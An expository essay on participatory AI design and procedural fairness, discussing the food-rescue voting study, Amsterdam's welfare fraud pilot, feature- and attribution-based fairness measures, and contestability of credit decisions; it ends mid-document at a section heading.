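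People can contribute to a system without governing it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems built from parts that many people supply. The researchers emphasise that they assembled and ran the systems centrally, so the contributors had no collective control.

When people take part matters as much as how much say they have. Borrowers who meet a bank before it decides to build anything can argue that it should spend the money on debt advice instead. Once the bank has decided to build a model, they can still dispute what the model predicts, then which fairness criterion it must meet, and finally how the bank runs it, including where the bank sets the threshold and who hears complaints. People who join late have to work within earlier decisions, so even a group with complete control over the fairness criterion can't fix a badly chosen prediction target. Meg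 Young, who researches participatory methods, argues that participation should start at the beginning, with affected communities directing developers to the problems they see.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects described as participatory vary widely and share no set of principles, so readers can infer little from the label alone about what participants could change.

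### Drawing the problem before choosing a target

A bad target often begins with a mistaken belief about cause and effect. The hospital that used health costs to find its sickest patients assumed that sicker people cost more, whatever their background. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) propose that affected people help write down such beliefs before anyone picks a target.

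The group first draws a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means the cause and effect rise and fall together, and a minus sign means one falls as the other rises. In the paper's lending example, payments raise a community's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher average score leads to more loans, which increase the number of borrowers.

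The group then draws a second diagram, which can run as a simulation. It separates stocks, which are quantities that build up over time, from the flows that increase or reduce them. Suppose a town has 1,000 borrowers. Each year 250 people take out loans, 150 finish repaying and 100 default, so the total stays the same. Then a factory closes and 150 people default in one year, leaving 950 borrowers and a lower average score. If the bank responds by making only 200 loans the next year, the total falls to 900, even though defaults have returned to normal. A snapshot of the bank's records would show the town's poor credit but not the factory closure.

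Participants can also correct the diagram. In the paper's version, people who default leave the system and no longer affect it. Someone from the town might point out that these people borrow from relatives, who then miss their own payments. The group would add an arrow and run the simulation again. In the hospital's case, patients might have drawn access to care as a separate cause of spending.

This method lets participants influence how the problem is defined, and it aims to teach them to build such models without help. In principle it leaves every decision open, but Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a company has often chosen machine learning before the discussion starts.

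They think involving Black patients would probably have prevented the hospital's mistake. That is plausible, but their paper is a proposal and reports no participants. Its evidence comes from other uses of the method in fields such as maternal health and food supply. A company could also accept the diagram and still predict costs because it already has the bills. The firm that sold car-loan leads switched to credit scores for a similar reason.

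### Voting on where donated food should go

*WeBuildAI* reports an attempt at direct participation at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers take surplus food from donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The staff wanted to spread donations more fairly but were unsure how to balance fairness against efficiency.

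The researchers recruited 23 people from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, and 15 completed the whole process. Each person first saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The recipients in a pair differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and how recently the organisation had received food. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor.

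Suppose someone gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both measured from 0 to 1. An organisation with poverty of 0.6 and travel time of 0.5 scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. Another with 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.5. The software assumes that people's choices are somewhat noisy, so it predicts that this person will prefer the first organisation more often than the second.

Participants also wrote scoring rules by hand, compared them with the software's version and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the software's version and five chose their own. One man kept his rules even though the software's version matched 90% of his later answers and his own matched 76%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

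For each donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The table shows how the count would work if everyone in each group agreed.

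| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C | B | A |
| Volunteers | 19 | C | B | A |
| Donors | 11 | B | C | A |

A gets 92 points, B gets 111 and C gets 97. B wins as a compromise, although only the donors put it first. A dispatcher at the charity then sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

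Participants could decide how much each factor counted and how much influence each group had. The researchers had chosen the factors after interviews, and they also chose the voting rule. Some participants approved of the rule but struggled to think of an alternative. The people who would eat the food did not take part, partly because the recipient organisations often had no reliable way to contact them.

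The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index fell from 68 under the staff's decisions to 42 under the algorithm. The half of organisations that had received the least got about 20% of donations instead of 5%. The algorithm also favoured poorer areas, and the median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

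These results are good for a simulation but don't show that participation produced them. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, though it did nothing to favour poorer areas. The researchers also didn't compare the algorithm with one that they or the staff had designed alone, which might have done as well. The better evidence for participation is that it corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave need as much weight as travel time.

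The method of asking also affected the answers. One staff member's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she chose between pairs, she put more weight on travel time because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. Anyone who wants to know what people think is fair therefore has to consider how the task might have shaped their replies.

### Writing one's own test of fairness

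The same problem arises in a study where people wrote their own fairness criteria. For *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 people with no training in AI, 12 of whom had obtained a loan. They studied a model that uses 20 features to classify loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes.

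The researchers first showed participants sample applicants and explained the features, how much each one mattered to the model, and which ones the law protects. They then asked each participant what fairness meant to them. Next, they explained eight existing fairness measures, such as demographic parity, and helped participants turn their ideas into something a computer could check. Each participant also set a threshold for how much unfairness to allow.

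The participants wrote 47 criteria between them.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People who wrote one |
|---|---|---|
| An existing outcome measure | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing outcome measures combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome measure | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about the use of features | 18 | 12 |

One participant required that changing an applicant's gender never change the model's prediction, and that men and women receive good ratings equally often. Another wanted to protect unskilled workers, a group that fairness audits usually leave out. Thirteen of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure applied it to features the researchers did not class as protected.

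Rules about features were the largest group, at 18 of 47. Ten of them barred the model from using certain features, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. Most of the others limited how much a feature could count or required one feature to count more than another.

The task probably encouraged this. Participants had studied the features before being asked how to assess whether "the AI" was fair. Almost all the software's options for procedural fairness were rules about features. The scenario didn't describe how the bank treated applicants, so participants had little reason to think about explanations or appeals.

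But participants went beyond the options the software gave them. It had no option for excluding a feature, so the researchers had to program those ten rules by hand during the sessions. The eight measures on the explanation cards all concerned outcomes, which should have steered people toward outcomes rather than inputs. The study is good evidence that people given a list of inputs object to some of them, but it doesn't show that they care more about inputs than about being heard. To test that, researchers could ask half the participants about fairness before showing them any features, and include the bank's complaints process in the scenario.

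Participants could change the test that a model had to pass, but the data, the target and the decision to use a credit model were already fixed. No bank had agreed to apply their criteria, and nobody had to reconcile them, though a real lender would have to. For example, one woman thought the bank shouldn't collect applicants' gender, while another preferred the model to have it, provided it made no difference to the result.

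### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, a system that officials planned to use on real applications. It scored applicants for social assistance on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged those whose applications seemed to need investigation. Investigators could demand bank records or visit a person's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

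In late 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others in a city with about 35,000 welfare recipients (at the end of 2024). After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of personal data and to variables such as year of birth. The developers removed potentially discriminatory variables in response, according to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, but continued with the project.

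Officials also chose the fairness criterion. They wanted the share of applicants wrongly flagged to be the same in every group, because a needless investigation can be distressing. Figures for the first model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that this choice mattered a great deal.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
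|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's criterion, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the gap they were concerned about.

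The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city, however, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse's findings are easier to check because it published its code and the city's aggregate figures.

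In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because he couldn't rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The Participation Council had changed the model's inputs, but its advice didn't stop the pilot, which went ahead a year later. The pilot ended after poor results and a separate warning from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher advising the city. Elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

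Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the system, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, since a Dutch childcare benefits system had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. But stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, replied that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead search for people who were entitled to assistance but hadn't applied, the sort of proposal people can make when they join before the purpose is settled.

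### Criticisms and replies

A common complaint is that consultation lends respectability to a settled plan, and Amsterdam illustrates it. In its account, the city calls citizen participation "crucial", although officials had rejected the council's main advice. Participation can also soften criticism. In the food study, eight people felt more sympathy for the charity afterwards, some because they had seen how hard its decisions were. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but an organisation could win the same sympathy without changing anything.

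Practitioners can answer that even limited consultation removed questionable variables in Amsterdam, and that direct participation makes people's input harder to ignore. The first point is true but modest. Direct participation has that effect only if the organisation commits to using the result. For example, a city could agree in advance that an objection from the people affected will trigger a vote of the elected council. Without such a commitment, people may stop taking part. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results causes fatigue.

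Participation also takes work, often unpaid. The food study asked for at least four hours over four sessions, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out after the first stage. Luo and colleagues gave each person a $20 voucher, about $12.60 an hour. Payment helps, but it doesn't free up time for someone who works shifts. Martin and colleagues also offer participants a skill, since a community that learns to model its own problems can use what it learned elsewhere. That seems a poor exchange for people who mainly want their benefits paid correctly, though a fair one for people who want the skill.

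The people who find time to take part are rarely typical. Eleven of Luo and colleagues' 18 participants had master's degrees. The charity's volunteers needed a car as well as spare time, and its poorest beneficiaries weren't represented directly. Both teams acknowledge the problem. The food researchers planned to recruit and train the recipient organisations' clients next.

How much representativeness matters depends on what participants are asked to do. One well-informed person can notice that a form treats age as a sign of fraud, and the objection is just as strong if the group is unrepresentative. But when participants vote on the weights in an algorithm, the result depends on who votes and how many votes they get. The charity's staff, who already ran the service, held nearly half the votes.

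Voting can also hide disagreement. In the example above, the algorithm would recommend B without revealing that staff and recipient organisations wanted opposite things. The food researchers anticipated this, so their software shows the dispatcher how each group ranked a recipient and how its score compares with the maximum. In the example, B's 111 out of 200 points would indicate a weak consensus. One volunteer hoped that staff would notice the differences and reconsider, though seeing them had also lowered her trust in the charity.

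*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a similar safeguard for allocating money to local projects. Citizens decide together how the algorithm should balance individual votes against shared values, and each later gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of the budget. The receipts reveal disagreement but don't resolve it. The food researchers accept that a polarised group might need open debate as well as a vote, and they hadn't tested their method on such a group.

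### A say in the rules and a say in one's own case

If Amsterdam's Participation Council had approved Smart Check, its members would have judged the system acceptable for applicants in general, knowing that it would wrongly flag some of them. They could not have known which ones, or why. For example, an applicant might have had several addresses on file because she had been sleeping at friends' homes, and only she could have explained that to an investigator.

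People who help to write a rule can still dispute its results in their own case. Citizens who vote for a tax, for example, can dispute their tax bills, because the tax office may have the wrong figures or may have misapplied the law. Most decision subjects won't have taken part in the design anyway, and some will apply years after it is finished.

Participants in the food study saw the need for both kinds of say. Almost all of them were glad that a person would make the final decision, even though they had built the algorithm themselves. The dispatcher might know things that the algorithm's eight factors could not record. A staff member gave the example of somebody at one organisation who loved peaches and made pies with them.

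Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly separates the two. One of his principles is that institutions the public already recognises should write the rules for AI. Another is that people should have access to a credible, impartial review of decisions about them, and to a real remedy. He argues that a good appeals process doesn't justify a company making the rules. Public backing for a rule also doesn't prevent it from being applied to a file that is wrong.

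A person has to know what is in such a file to correct it, and a seat on an advisory council would not let them see it. Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, a critic of Dutch welfare, who wants citizens to see everything the municipality holds on them, including files, notifications and caseworkers' notes.

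## Measuring procedural fairness inside a model

When Luo and colleagues asked people to define fairness for a loan model, many wrote rules about which features it could use. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues had already built a measure on this idea in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They define a model's procedural fairness as the share of people who think it is fair to use every one of its features. As an example of an unfair process, they describe a court that grants bail based on the criminal history of the defendant's father.

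### Asking people which features are fair

The definition has three versions, which Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, write out as formulas. Each has the same form:

score = people who accept every feature the model uses ÷ people asked

In the first version, people judge each feature without knowing how it affects the results. In the second, if a feature makes the model more accurate, the score also counts people who accept it only for that reason. In the third, if a feature increases the disparity between groups, the score counts only people who would accept it despite that. Researchers test for both effects by training the model with and without the feature.

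Suppose a loan model uses income, missed payments and postcode, and researchers ask 100 people about each feature. All three make the model more accurate, but only postcode increases the disparity between groups. The table shows how many people count as accepting each feature.

| Version | Income | Missed payments | Postcode | All three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without knowing the effects | 100 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 0.50 |
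| If it raises accuracy | 100 | 95 | 80 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Even if it raises disparity | 100 | 90 | 30 | 25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, 10 people object to missed payments and 40 others object to postcode, which leaves 50 who accept every feature. The model scores 0.50 even though most people accept each feature. If the bank dropped postcode, the first score would rise to 0.90.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about the features in two real datasets. They used algorithms to search for sets of features that balanced the procedural fairness score against accuracy. On these data, they could make models procedurally fairer with little loss of outcome fairness, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

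This is the only measure in this section based on public opinion, but it has odd consequences. A bank that flips a coin for every applicant gets a perfect score, because it uses no features that anyone could object to. The measure also doesn't account for facts that the model leaves out, such as the reason an applicant missed her payments. Bian and You add that people's judgments may be prejudiced and may change as they learn more.

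### Comparing explanations for similar people

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. It might have access to race and barely use it, or give income more weight for men than for women. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, therefore propose a different definition: a model is procedurally fair to two groups if it uses similar reasoning for similar people in each. (This is not the team that criticised predictive optimization.)

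They represent a model's reasoning by feature attributions, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, and they mainly use a method called SHAP. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.70 and our applicant scores 0.77. The bank's average prediction would be 0.80 if it knew only her income and 0.60 if it knew only about her missed payments. Income adds 0.10 if the bank learns it first (0.80 − 0.70) and 0.17 if it learns it second (0.77 − 0.60). SHAP averages the two, so income contributes 0.135. By the same method, missed payments contribute −0.065. The two contributions add up to 0.07, the difference between her score and the average.

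To compare two groups, Wang and colleagues pick 50 people at random from the first and find the most similar person to each in the second. They then do the same in the other direction, which gives 100 pairs. The measure is

GPF = d(E₁, E₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the attributions for the matched people in each group, and d tests whether the two sets differ. The test shuffles people between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much as the real ones. That proportion, a p-value, is the output. If it is above 0.05, the model counts as fair.

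An output of 0.9 means only that the test found no sign of a difference, not that the model is 90% fair. The test can miss a real difference if it uses too few pairs. Wang and colleagues found that their measure became better at detecting unfair models as they added pairs.

The researchers tested the measure on one artificial and eight real datasets, building a fair and an unfair model for each. The fair models used only features with little or no correlation with group membership, and scored above 0.9 on all but one dataset. The unfair models all scored 0.012 or less. The test is weaker than it seems, because the researchers confirmed that the second set of models was unfair from the same kind of attributions that the measure uses.

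The exception was German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, where the fair model scored 0.525. The researchers had only 200 people to choose pairs from, so many of the pairs were not very similar. When they searched all 1,000 records for better matches, the score rose to 0.708. In a small dataset, poor matches can therefore make a fair model look less fair.

They also trained an ordinary model of their own, separate from the COMPAS tool, on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. It scored 0.619 and so passed, even though its rates of positive predictions for Black and other defendants differed by 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's decision process can be fair and still produce unequal results. That follows from their definition, which compares people only on their recorded data. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's single mother and the borrower who had suffered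 no comparable injustice could therefore have similar records, get similar attributions and count as fairly treated.

The measure can at least identify features whose attributions differ between groups, which Wang and colleagues did by testing one feature at a time. In Adult, a set of American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, sex and family relationship were among these features in every run. A follow-up paper, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), presents a way to use the measure during training, so that developers don't have to repair the model afterwards.

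### Explaining one person against two groups

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, keep the person the same and change the group they compare her with. They use integrated gradients, an attribution method that explains how a person's score differs from that of a reference point called the baseline. For each feature, it calculates

attribution = (her value − baseline value) × average slope

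where the slope is how fast the model's output changes with that feature, averaged along a straight line from the baseline to her.

The method explains each person's score twice, using a different baseline each time. For someone who repaid a loan, the first baseline is the average repayer in group 0 and the second is the average repayer in group 1. Each explanation is a list of feature attributions, scaled to length 1 so that only the features' relative importance matters. The person's disparity is proportional to the distance between the two scaled lists, g₀ and g₁, and the model's disparity is the average over everyone. A disparity of zero means that the choice of baseline group makes no difference to the scaled explanations. Training minimises the model's disparity together with its prediction errors and a penalty for unequal outcomes.

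They compared their method with six others on German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and data from a bank's marketing campaign, and it had the lowest disparity on all four datasets. On German Credit, for example, the disparity was 0.190 for a model with no fairness constraint and 0.066 for theirs. Accuracy hardly changed. But they report two very different disparities for an unconstrained COMPAS model, 0.193 in the main comparison and 0.030 in a later test, without explaining why.

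Popoola and Sheppard then asked whether models that satisfy equalised odds also give similar explanations. Across 140 training runs, the gap in equalised odds explained 5.9% of the variance in explanation disparity (a correlation of 0.24). The correlation was 0.38 on German Credit and close to zero on Adult.

This is reasonable evidence that, for these models, a good result on equalised odds is a poor guide to the other measure. The remaining 94% of the variance is not necessarily hidden unfairness. Twenty of the 140 runs used the new method, which is designed to lower explanation disparity. On COMPAS, five of the seven methods had the same average gap in equalised odds, so that gap could explain little of the variance. Some of the variance may also come from how the measure works.

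For example, a model might add up income and years in a job, with equal weight, without using anyone's group. An applicant has 6 units of each. The average repayer in group 0 has 3 units of income and 2 of job years, so the applicant's attributions are 3 and 4, or 0.6 and 0.8 after scaling. The average repayer in group 1 has 2 and 3, which gives attributions of 4 and 3, or 0.8 and 0.6. The model treats everyone the same way, and the two explanations are 0.28 apart only because their baselines differ.

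### Matching loan applicants

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, make this criticism of group baselines themselves and propose a measure for credit that avoids them. For each applicant, they find the most similar person in the other group who had the same true outcome. They match people only on "financial" features, such as income and debt, and leave out features such as postcode that may stand in for race. They then explain both people's scores using the same baseline. If g and h are the two lists of attributions, again scaled to length 1, the measure is

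CEC = ½ × distance between g and h

averaged over all applicants. It runs from 0, when the explanations are in proportion, to 1, when they are opposites.

Popoola and Sheppard are most concerned about hidden bias, their term for cases where matched people get the same prediction for different reasons. The table compares an ordinary model with one they trained to reduce CEC.

| Data | CEC, ordinary model | CEC, new method | Hidden bias, ordinary model | Hidden bias, new method |
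|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.56 | 0.21 | 68% | 17% |
| Adult | 0.48 | 0.08 | 68% | 1% |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 51% | 1% |
| Artificial | 0.29 | 0.28 | 39% | 30% |

In the paper's text, the new method's CEC for mortgages is 0.26. Three methods that aim at equal outcomes, including the threshold method of Hardt and colleagues, raised the share with hidden bias on German Credit to about 90%. Popoola and Sheppard explain that these methods make the predictions agree but not the reasons for them.

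The results on artificial data are a reason for caution about the measure. In these data, the right answer depended only on financial features, which had no connection with group membership. The ordinary model predicted the answers almost perfectly, so there was little reason to expect it to treat the groups differently, yet the measure found hidden bias in 39% of cases. Imperfect matches could explain this. In the earlier example, suppose the applicant's match has 7 units of income and 5 of job years. With group 0's baseline for both, the attributions are 3 and 4 for the applicant and 4 and 3 for her match, so CEC is 0.14 even though the model treats them identically. The paper acknowledges that such differences can remain, but says they depend on the quality of the match and aren't discrimination.

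One of the paper's models may also have simply learned to approve everyone. When the researchers trained a German Credit model only for accuracy and low CEC, the gap in equalised odds fell to exactly zero. They suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to equal outcomes, but a model that approved everyone would also have no gap. Because 70% of the people in these data are good risks, such a model would have an F1 (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.8235, which matches the F1 the paper reports to four decimal places.

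Choosing the financial features is also a moral judgment. For German Credit, the researchers included age and number of dependants, which many people would not accept as measures of financial merit. The survey used by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues would be one way to find out how many people object.

### Removing objectionable causes

Some researchers look for unfairness in the data-generating process, the chain of causes that produced the records. They draw it as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, such as from sex to marital status and from marital status to income. Earlier methods added up the effects of all the objectionable paths and trained the model to make the total zero. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* that this can also change the effects of causes that nobody objected to, by amounts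 that differ between methods. They call the result "disguised procedural unfairness".

Their own method first trains a model with no fairness constraint. It then sends the same fixed value, called a reference point, along each objectionable arrow for everyone, and leaves the other arrows alone. Suppose a model's prediction is

0.3 + 0.05 × years of training + 0.2 if married

A single person with four years of training gets 0.5, and a married person with the same training gets 0.7. If the arrow from marriage is objectionable, the method can treat both as married, so that both get 0.7 and a year of training still adds 0.05.

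The user supplies the graph, a list of objectionable arrows and a definition of the least advantaged people. The method picks the reference points that give those people the highest average prediction, and returns new predictions for everyone. On the Adult data, where the objectionable arrows ran from sex and marital status to income, the method treated everyone as female for the first arrow and as married for the second. This raised the rate of favourable predictions for women, while an earlier method that switched women's recorded sex lowered it.

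Tang and colleagues base their method on Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it. They add two of his requirements. The first is that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, so the model must leave unobjectionable causes unchanged. The second is that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, and the method uses this requirement to choose its reference points.

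The paper's link to Rawls is loose. Choosing a procedure because it gives certain people better predictions means judging it by its results, but pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging results. Rawls also wrote his principles for a society's main institutions, while the paper treats a single decision system as a small version of one.

The method also has a practical problem, because treating everyone in the example as single would make the two people equal just as well, at 0.5 each. If a bank has money for only 100 loans, the choice of status makes no difference, because it moves everyone's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the bank uses a fixed threshold, more people get loans, but the score no longer estimates their chance of repaying. The method is more useful for making people say which causes they object to, so that others can disagree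 with them.

### Xiang and Raji's objection

Xiang and Raji (2019) argue in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that machine-learning researchers have adopted the term "procedural fairness" but lost its legal meaning. They call the feature-based measure "narrow and misguided". In law, they write, procedural justice seeks just outcomes through repeated processes and close examination of the structures that guide human decisions. Researchers should therefore study the system around the algorithm, including whether people can contest its decisions and whether anyone exercised due diligence.

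They wrote this before the attribution measures existed, but it applies to those as well. Someone judging a benefits agency's procedure would ask whether it gave the claimant notice, heard her side, gave her reasons and let her appeal. The formulas above include none of these. Like the outcome measures, they give the same score to a bank that investigates complaints and a bank that deletes them, if both use the same model.

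Robodebt would probably have scored well on the attribution measures, because it applied the same averaging to everyone, whatever their sex or ethnicity. The measures would not have shown that the government was making people disprove debts they didn't owe.

Xiang and Raji also give grounds to doubt Popoola and Sheppard's claim that a lender breaks American law if it judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history, even if it approves both equally often. According to Xiang and Raji, the key question in a disparate treatment case is whether someone intended to discriminate, and an algorithm has no intentions. A high CEC would therefore be a reason to investigate the lender, but wouldn't be enough to prove disparate treatment.

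The lender is still a good example of what the measures are for. If its error rates were equal, it would satisfy equalised odds despite its double standard. A hearing might not expose the double standard either, because a woman who appealed would see only her own explanation, which could be accurate and sound reasonable. Someone has to compare the explanations of many men and women to find it. This supports using the measures alongside hearings and appeals, though "consistency", which is only one of Leventhal's six criteria, would be a better name for what the attribution measures assess.

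### How far to trust the explanations

An auditor can find a double standard this way only if the attributions describe what the model does. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, reports that developers can make SHAP and a similar method, LIME, produce misleading explanations. Both methods feed a model many artificial combinations of features. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises these combinations and gives fair answers to them while discriminating against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced after training can't certify that a model is procedurally fair.

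Attributions can mislead. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered a model so that a sensitive feature appeared less important, but the model remained unfair. In the Wang team's own tests, SHAP and two other attribution methods gave almost identical results, but the team compared them only on logistic regression, a simple type of model for which the results can differ little. The results may differ more on the neural networks that the team used elsewhere.

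Using attributions during training avoids some of these problems, because the developer can see inside the model. But it rewards the model for producing similar attributions, which isn't always the same as treating people alike. An auditor could check such a model with an attribution method that wasn't used in training. In their credit paper, Popoola and Sheppard leave that comparison for future work.

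Even accurate and equal attributions may not help people equally. The survey distinguishes such attributions from a person's ability to understand an explanation and act on it, which no existing measure captures. Two applicants might both learn that missed payments lowered their scores by 0.065, but only one might know how to get a mistake in her payment record corrected.

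## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Suppose the bank tells the applicant who scored 0.77 that she would have got the loan with two missed payments on her record instead of three. She could wait until the oldest one drops off her file and apply again, or she could tell the bank that one of the three wasn't hers. Waiting is a form of recourse, in which she treats the decision as correct and looks for something she can change about herself. If she disputes the record, she is contesting the decision, and the bank has to make the change.

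In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) explain why information that helps a person seek recourse is often useless for contesting a decision, and vice versa. Recourse concerns a future application, and a bank and a loan applicant can cooperate on it because both gain if she becomes a safer borrower. If she contests a past decision, however, the bank may prefer that she never finds its mistake. The information each task requires can also differ. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for another internship. If she learns that she would have got the interview had she been three years younger, she can't change her age, but she has a strong reason to complain. An employer that tells her only about the internship leaves her to fix a problem that the employer may have caused.

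Researchers have worked much more on recourse than on contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues think this is mainly because contestability lacked a precise definition, and they provide one.

### Three decisions about one applicant

Their framework compares the bank's decision with two decisions it should have made by its own standards. As before, y is 1 if the applicant would repay, x is her true features and c is the threshold. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays. The bank knows neither y nor p(x). It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the features in its file, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

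Suppose that our applicant would repay, that 84% of people with her true record repay, and that a payment wrongly recorded as missed lowers her score to 0.77.

| Decision | Approve if | Result for her |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | Approve |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) is above c | Approve |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) is above c | Refuse |

She can contest the refusal on normative grounds because it differs from the first row, and on epistemic grounds because it differs from the second. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about some possible applicant with features similar to hers. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if it gives such an applicant the wrong probability, even if the decision is right.

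If her file is accurate and the decision about her is wrong, then the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near her case, and so it also gives a wrong probability there. But a wrong probability near her case doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, and a wrong decision near her case may not be the decision about her. Since most models make errors somewhere, showing that there is an error near her case gives the bank little reason to change its decision about her.

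### Why the usual explanations fall short

Many researchers expected explanations of a model's behaviour to help people contest its decisions, because a person would notice when an explanation conflicted with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three popular explanation methods and argue that, even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby.

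A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have received a different decision. Using the German Credit records, the researchers trained a decision tree that refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should help. But if the two applications deserve the same answer, all this proves is that the tree was wrong about one of them, and its mistake may have been the approval. (The example is an extreme one. The researchers picked it from all the refused applicants, and their tree was right only 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

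When two similar applicants get different decisions, the approval can be the mistake, as an artificial example shows. Suppose applicants have a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, and their true probability of repaying equals x. The bank uses a threshold of 0.5 to approve loans. The model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while one at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant can fairly say that the model is inconsistent, but the bank should have refused both because their true probabilities are below 0.5.

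LIME runs the model on slightly altered versions of an applicant and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. An applicant could use it to discover that a feature moves her score in the wrong direction. In the artificial case, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.8 as x rises from 0.55 to 0.6, when it should rise, and LIME could reveal this to an applicant at 0.6. But everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 deserves a loan and gets one, so the faulty scores haven't led to a wrong decision about her or anyone near her.

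The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which almost all similar applicants get the same decision, such as having a certain type of bank account and a loan of more than 31 months. An applicant might object that savings like hers should be enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if her rule and the Anchor overlap enough, the model must be wrong about some similar applicant. Their argument is less convincing here than for the other methods. If her rule is correct and she has the savings, the bank was wrong to refuse her, and she doesn't need an Anchor to show it. Their counterexample is a person who doesn't meet the rule's conditions. In practice, it is hard to know that the rule is correct, because a fact that seems sufficient, such as a high salary, may not be once the bank considers large debts.

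### When equally good models disagree

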